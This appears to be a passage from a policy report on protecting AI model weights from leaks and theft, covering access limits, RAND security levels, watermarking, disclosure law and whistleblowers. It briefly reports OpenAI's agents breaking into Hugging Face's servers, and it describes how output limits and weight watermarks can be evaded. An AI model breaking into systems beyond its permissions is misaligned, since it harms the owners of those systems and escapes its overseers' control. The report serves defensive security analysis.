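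A government might also keep a stolen model to itself. The public would then gain nothing from the theft, but the owner would have no leaked copy to examine and might not know that anyone had taken the file.

### Fewer holders or stronger deterrence?

Suppose 50 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, by the same calculation as for independent release groups. The table compares two ways of reducing that chance.

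| People who can copy the weights | Each person's yearly chance of leaking | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.5%, because prosecution deters half of the leaks | 22% | 71% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% |

Deterrence would have to cut each person's chance of leaking the weights from 1% to 0.1% to reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of people with access from 50 to five. No evidence from piracy cases suggests that prosecution has an effect that large and lasting.

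The 1% is invented and probably much too high. At that rate, five companies with 50 such people each would have two or three leaks a year in total, yet none of the known public leaks involved the strongest model of its time. The comparison still holds at lower rates. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 5%. Deterrence would lower it to 2.5%, while reducing the number of holders to five would lower it to 0.5%.

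The table probably overstates the benefit of the cut, because it gives everyone the same risk. A company that takes access away from its 45 most trustworthy employees gains much less than the table shows. The five who remain may also attract more attention from spies. Neither method stops outsiders. If hackers have a separate 10% chance of stealing the file each year, the total risk is 30% with deterrence and 14% with five holders, and it can't fall below 10% however loyal the staff are.

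Experts disagree about whether a company could work with so few people. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the "low tens". Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile, since researchers need to work with the model.

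RAND suggests separating the ability to use weights from the ability to copy them. Under one of its benchmarks, 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. With the 1% chance above, 20 copiers would mean an 18% yearly risk of a leak.

Limiting how much data people can take out works because model files are so large. If a researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model would take more than 80 years. But a thief can make do with less by, for example, rounding the weights or taking only part of the model. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. One researcher could then copy it in about eight years, and 50 accounts working together could do it in two months.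 RAND also gives the example of a stricter limit, which lets all users together take out less than 1% of the model's size per year. Under that limit, copying even a tenth of the model would take at least ten years.

### What would stop the attackers that courts can't reach?

RAND groups its recommendations into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The last column below is a judgement about prosecution based on the cases in this report, not part of RAND's scheme.

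| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Could prosecution deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, a second login step | Often, if police can identify them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests | Sometimes, depending on where they live |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Limits on copying, background checks | Most likely for insiders |
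| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into the hardware, four independent layers of defence | Rarely |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network (except when customers use the model), eight layers of defence | Hardly ever |

The attackers at the top of the scale are both the most capable and the least afraid of prosecution. Protecting weights from them therefore depends almost entirely on preventing theft, and RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) set out a first revision of requirements for data centres that aim to reach SL5, but it doesn't show that any have done so.

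RAND's plan includes prosecution as a small part of the SL3 programme against insiders. The company may tell employees that it will "aggressively prosecute" anyone who tampers with sensitive files, and RAND adds that having staff sign a statement to this effect seems to make them more careful. A warning takes almost no money or effort, so a company has little reason to leave it out even if it deters only a few people.

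Prevention and prosecution also support each other. The logs a company uses to detect unusual copying can become evidence in court, and a company with weak security may struggle to prove that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. The figure excludes thieves who were never caught, but it suggests that colleagues can sometimes stop a theft before it happens.

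A threatened or blackmailed employee is harder to protect against, because someone whose family is in danger may fear a foreign government more than an American prison. RAND lists extortion and planted job applicants among 38 possible routes to the weights. If several people have to approve each copy, spies have to coerce all of them.

### What have developers done?

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about how its security rules have changed. In May 2025 it described how it was implementing its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard aimed to stop most attackers from stealing weights, but it did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, including those working through an insider.

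Anthropic replaced its wider safety policy in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them "up to and including the CEO", with reference to RAND's SL4. This recommendation doesn't imply that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Anthropic describes the targets in its new security plans as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and writes that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

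A company that slows its researchers with strict controls may fall behind competitors that don't, while a theft could harm people far beyond the company. Prosecution doesn't fix this problem, because the punishment falls on the thief and the developer still decides how much security to buy. No developer seems to have publicly claimed to meet SL5.

Securing the file doesn't secure the running model either. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models through human-feedback platforms while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could question the models without having the weights, so even perfect security for the file would not have prevented them from misusing the models.

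### Could marks in the weights identify a leaker?

A company that shares weights with several partners could give each a slightly different file, as studios do with watermarked films. A model has billions of numbers, and tiny changes to some of them barely affect its answers.

One method traces leaks by adding or subtracting a very small amount at each of a million secret positions in the weights. Each recipient's copy has a different random sequence of additions and subtractions. When a copy leaks, the owner subtracts the original weights from it and checks which recipient's sequence best matches the differences.

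Rounding or further training changes the numbers too, but these changes shouldn't follow anyone's secret sequence. If they vary at each place with a standard deviation of σ, and the mark shifts each number by ε, the true recipient's score over N places stands out from chance by

√N × ε/σ standard deviations.

With a million places, √N is 1,000, so a mark only 1% as large as the other changes stands out by 1,000 × 0.01, or ten standard deviations. The owner can find the mark even though it is invisible at any single place.

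A model's billions of weights can easily hold the 30,000 marked places that Tardos's code needed for five colluders, which are hard to fit into a film. Colluders can still weaken the marks by averaging their copies. If five do so, each person's mark shrinks to a fifth of its strength, and the score in the example falls from ten standard deviations to two. Using 100 million places would raise the score to 20. A thief can also reorder parts of the network without changing its answers, so the owner has to line the file up with the original before checking for marks.

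Another method, called fingerprinting, trains the model to give a preset reply to a secret prompt. The owner can test for it without having the suspected copy's file, as long as the suspected thief lets people query the model. Recent papers measure how often the secret prompts still produce the preset reply after someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new material).

Fingerprinting methods differ sharply in how well they survive fine-tuning. *EverTracer* (2025) found that the success rate of one older method, HashChain, fell to almost zero. Another, IF, survived in some models but fell to zero in some versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *PREE* (2025) also found both methods close to zero after large-scale fine-tuning, while its own fingerprints worked more than 92% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 50% afterwards. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested fine-tuning on two public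 datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. Most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly, and the fingerprints also survived rounding.

A rate of 50% may be enough, because if ten of 20 secret prompts produce replies that an unrelated model would almost never give, coincidence is a poor explanation. But each new paper tested its own method, and fine-tuning on standard datasets is a milder test than an attack by a thief who knows how the mark works and tries to destroy it. Many fingerprints are also designed to show who owns a model. To show who leaked it, the owner has to put a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy.

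Marks help least when weights stay on the developer's own servers, as the best weights usually do. Employees there typically work with the same copy, so a mark would identify the server but not the person responsible. Marks are more useful when a developer sends files to hosting companies or early customers, as Mistral did with the model that leaked as miqu. But if a government runs a stolen model in secret, nobody outside can examine the file or try the prompts that would reveal a mark.

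### How much time does secrecy buy?

Software pirates could rarely get the game they wanted legally for free, but someone who wants a capable AI model can download an open-weight one. The damage from a leak therefore depends partly on how much more capable closed models are than open-weight ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score. Its *Open-weight models* reports, in a finding dated 29 May 2026, that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was eight points on that score, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months and seven points, so these figures give no clear sign that open models are catching up.

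Keeping a model secret may therefore provide only about four months' lead before the public can lawfully download one with similar general abilities. That lead can be worth a great deal to a company, since customers pay for the best model, but it gives society much less lasting protection than one might expect from secrecy.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, based on the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly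 weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Delaying a leak by a few months could matter a lot. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its owner can first let defenders use it to find and fix them. If the weights leak on the first day, criminals get the same tool before the repairs are finished. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare. A delay helps only if defenders use it, though, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

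These estimates may also understate what a thief could gain. They compare released models, but a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so stealing it early would give a longer lead. The estimates also average the lag across past models, which makes them a poor guide to a sudden jump in one dangerous ability.

But competitors can narrow the gap without stealing the weights, by training their own models on a closed model's answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying abilities this way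 on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. These are accusations, and it isn't clear how much of the open models' progress depends on such copying. If much of it does, better checks on accounts might extend a developer's lead more than prosecuting people who leak weights.

Know-how can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the methods developers use to improve models can leak in a short conversation. An employee who changes jobs may take the idea behind the next model without copying any file, and limits on output would not detect this.

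### Lawful publication is a separate question

When a developer publishes its own weights, prosecutors have no leaker or thief to charge, and taking down copies would be pointless because the owner wants people to have them. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. Even if prosecution prevented every leak, another company could still lawfully publish a model with the same dangerous abilities a few months later.

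Governments could only prevent this by restricting publication itself. But in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, CBS News reports. Hugging Face, for example, had just used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards on closed models blocked some of its investigation.

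Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Publishing the weights may still do more good than harm, though the balance may differ between a general chatbot and a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. American policy doesn't seem to have settled how to treat open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

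### Must developers secure weights or report a theft?

Some AI developers have a legal duty to protect their weights, but the requirements are looser than RAND's security levels. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply with a fairly modest plan.

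SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. A company that discovers a theft before anyone has used the model to cause harm may therefore have no duty under this provision to tell California, even though that is when a warning could most help police and other developers.

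The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. It asks for a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Best practice is hard to define in such a new field, so regulators may struggle to prove that a company fell short.

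American stock-market rules adopted in 2023 also require listed companies to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This could cover the theft of a valuable model. But the rules exist to inform investors, and a large company might decide that losing one model wouldn't affect its finances enough to be material.

Prosecution depends on these reports more than it did in piracy cases. Pirated releases appeared in public with a group's name on them, so police didn't need a publisher to tell them about a leak. A quiet theft of weights may be visible only to the owner, and the owner may keep it secret to protect its reputation. RAND's benchmarks include reporting severe breaches to law enforcement from SL2 upwards, but they are voluntary.

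### Would strict secrecy silence whistleblowers?

Secrecy protects a model's owner whether or not the owner deserves it. If five people control the weights of a very powerful model, they may gain influence that nobody outside the group can check. Anthropic raised a similar worry about China in its July 2026 statement on open weights, suggesting that the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret" and given only to China's army and its security ministry. A critic could reasonably ask what protects the public if an American company or agency misuses a secret model.

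Threats of prosecution can also discourage people who never meant to release weights. Trade-secret law covers test results and internal messages as well as models, so an employee who copies a document showing that a model helped with a biological weapon may fear the same charge as someone who sells the model to a competitor. The more often a company reminds its staff that it prosecutes leaks, the stronger this fear is likely to be.

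The usual reply is that the law can protect people who report dangers without protecting those who release weights. American law already does this to some extent. Since 2016, people have been immune from trade-secret charges when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

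Both protections have gaps. The 2016 immunity is little help if the dangerous activity is legal, as it may often be when regulation is this new. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify. It covers reports to managers and the authorities, but not to newspapers. Extending SB 53 to all staff and contractors would strengthen the reply considerably and wouldn't make it easier to steal a model.

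People can also warn the public without handing over confidential files. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, WDBO reported. A general warning like this is legally safer than leaking a document, but it gives outsiders less evidence to check.

Messages and test results would usually be better evidence than the weights because, unlike the weights, they can show what managers knew. Outsiders might need to examine the weights to prove a claim about the model itself, such as that it contains a hidden instruction to favour its owner. But inspectors could do that on the company's servers without anyone publishing the file.

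Protecting whistleblowers doesn't fully answer the worry about concentrated power, because a report to the authorities leaves the model with the same few people, and may achieve nothing if the authorities are involved in the abuse. An employee who believes this might see a leak as the only remedy. But a leak would also give the model to criminals and hostile governments, and nobody could reverse it if the employee had misjudged the danger. It makes more sense to give courts, legislators and outside inspectors power over the owner than to let any employee with access decide whether to release the model.
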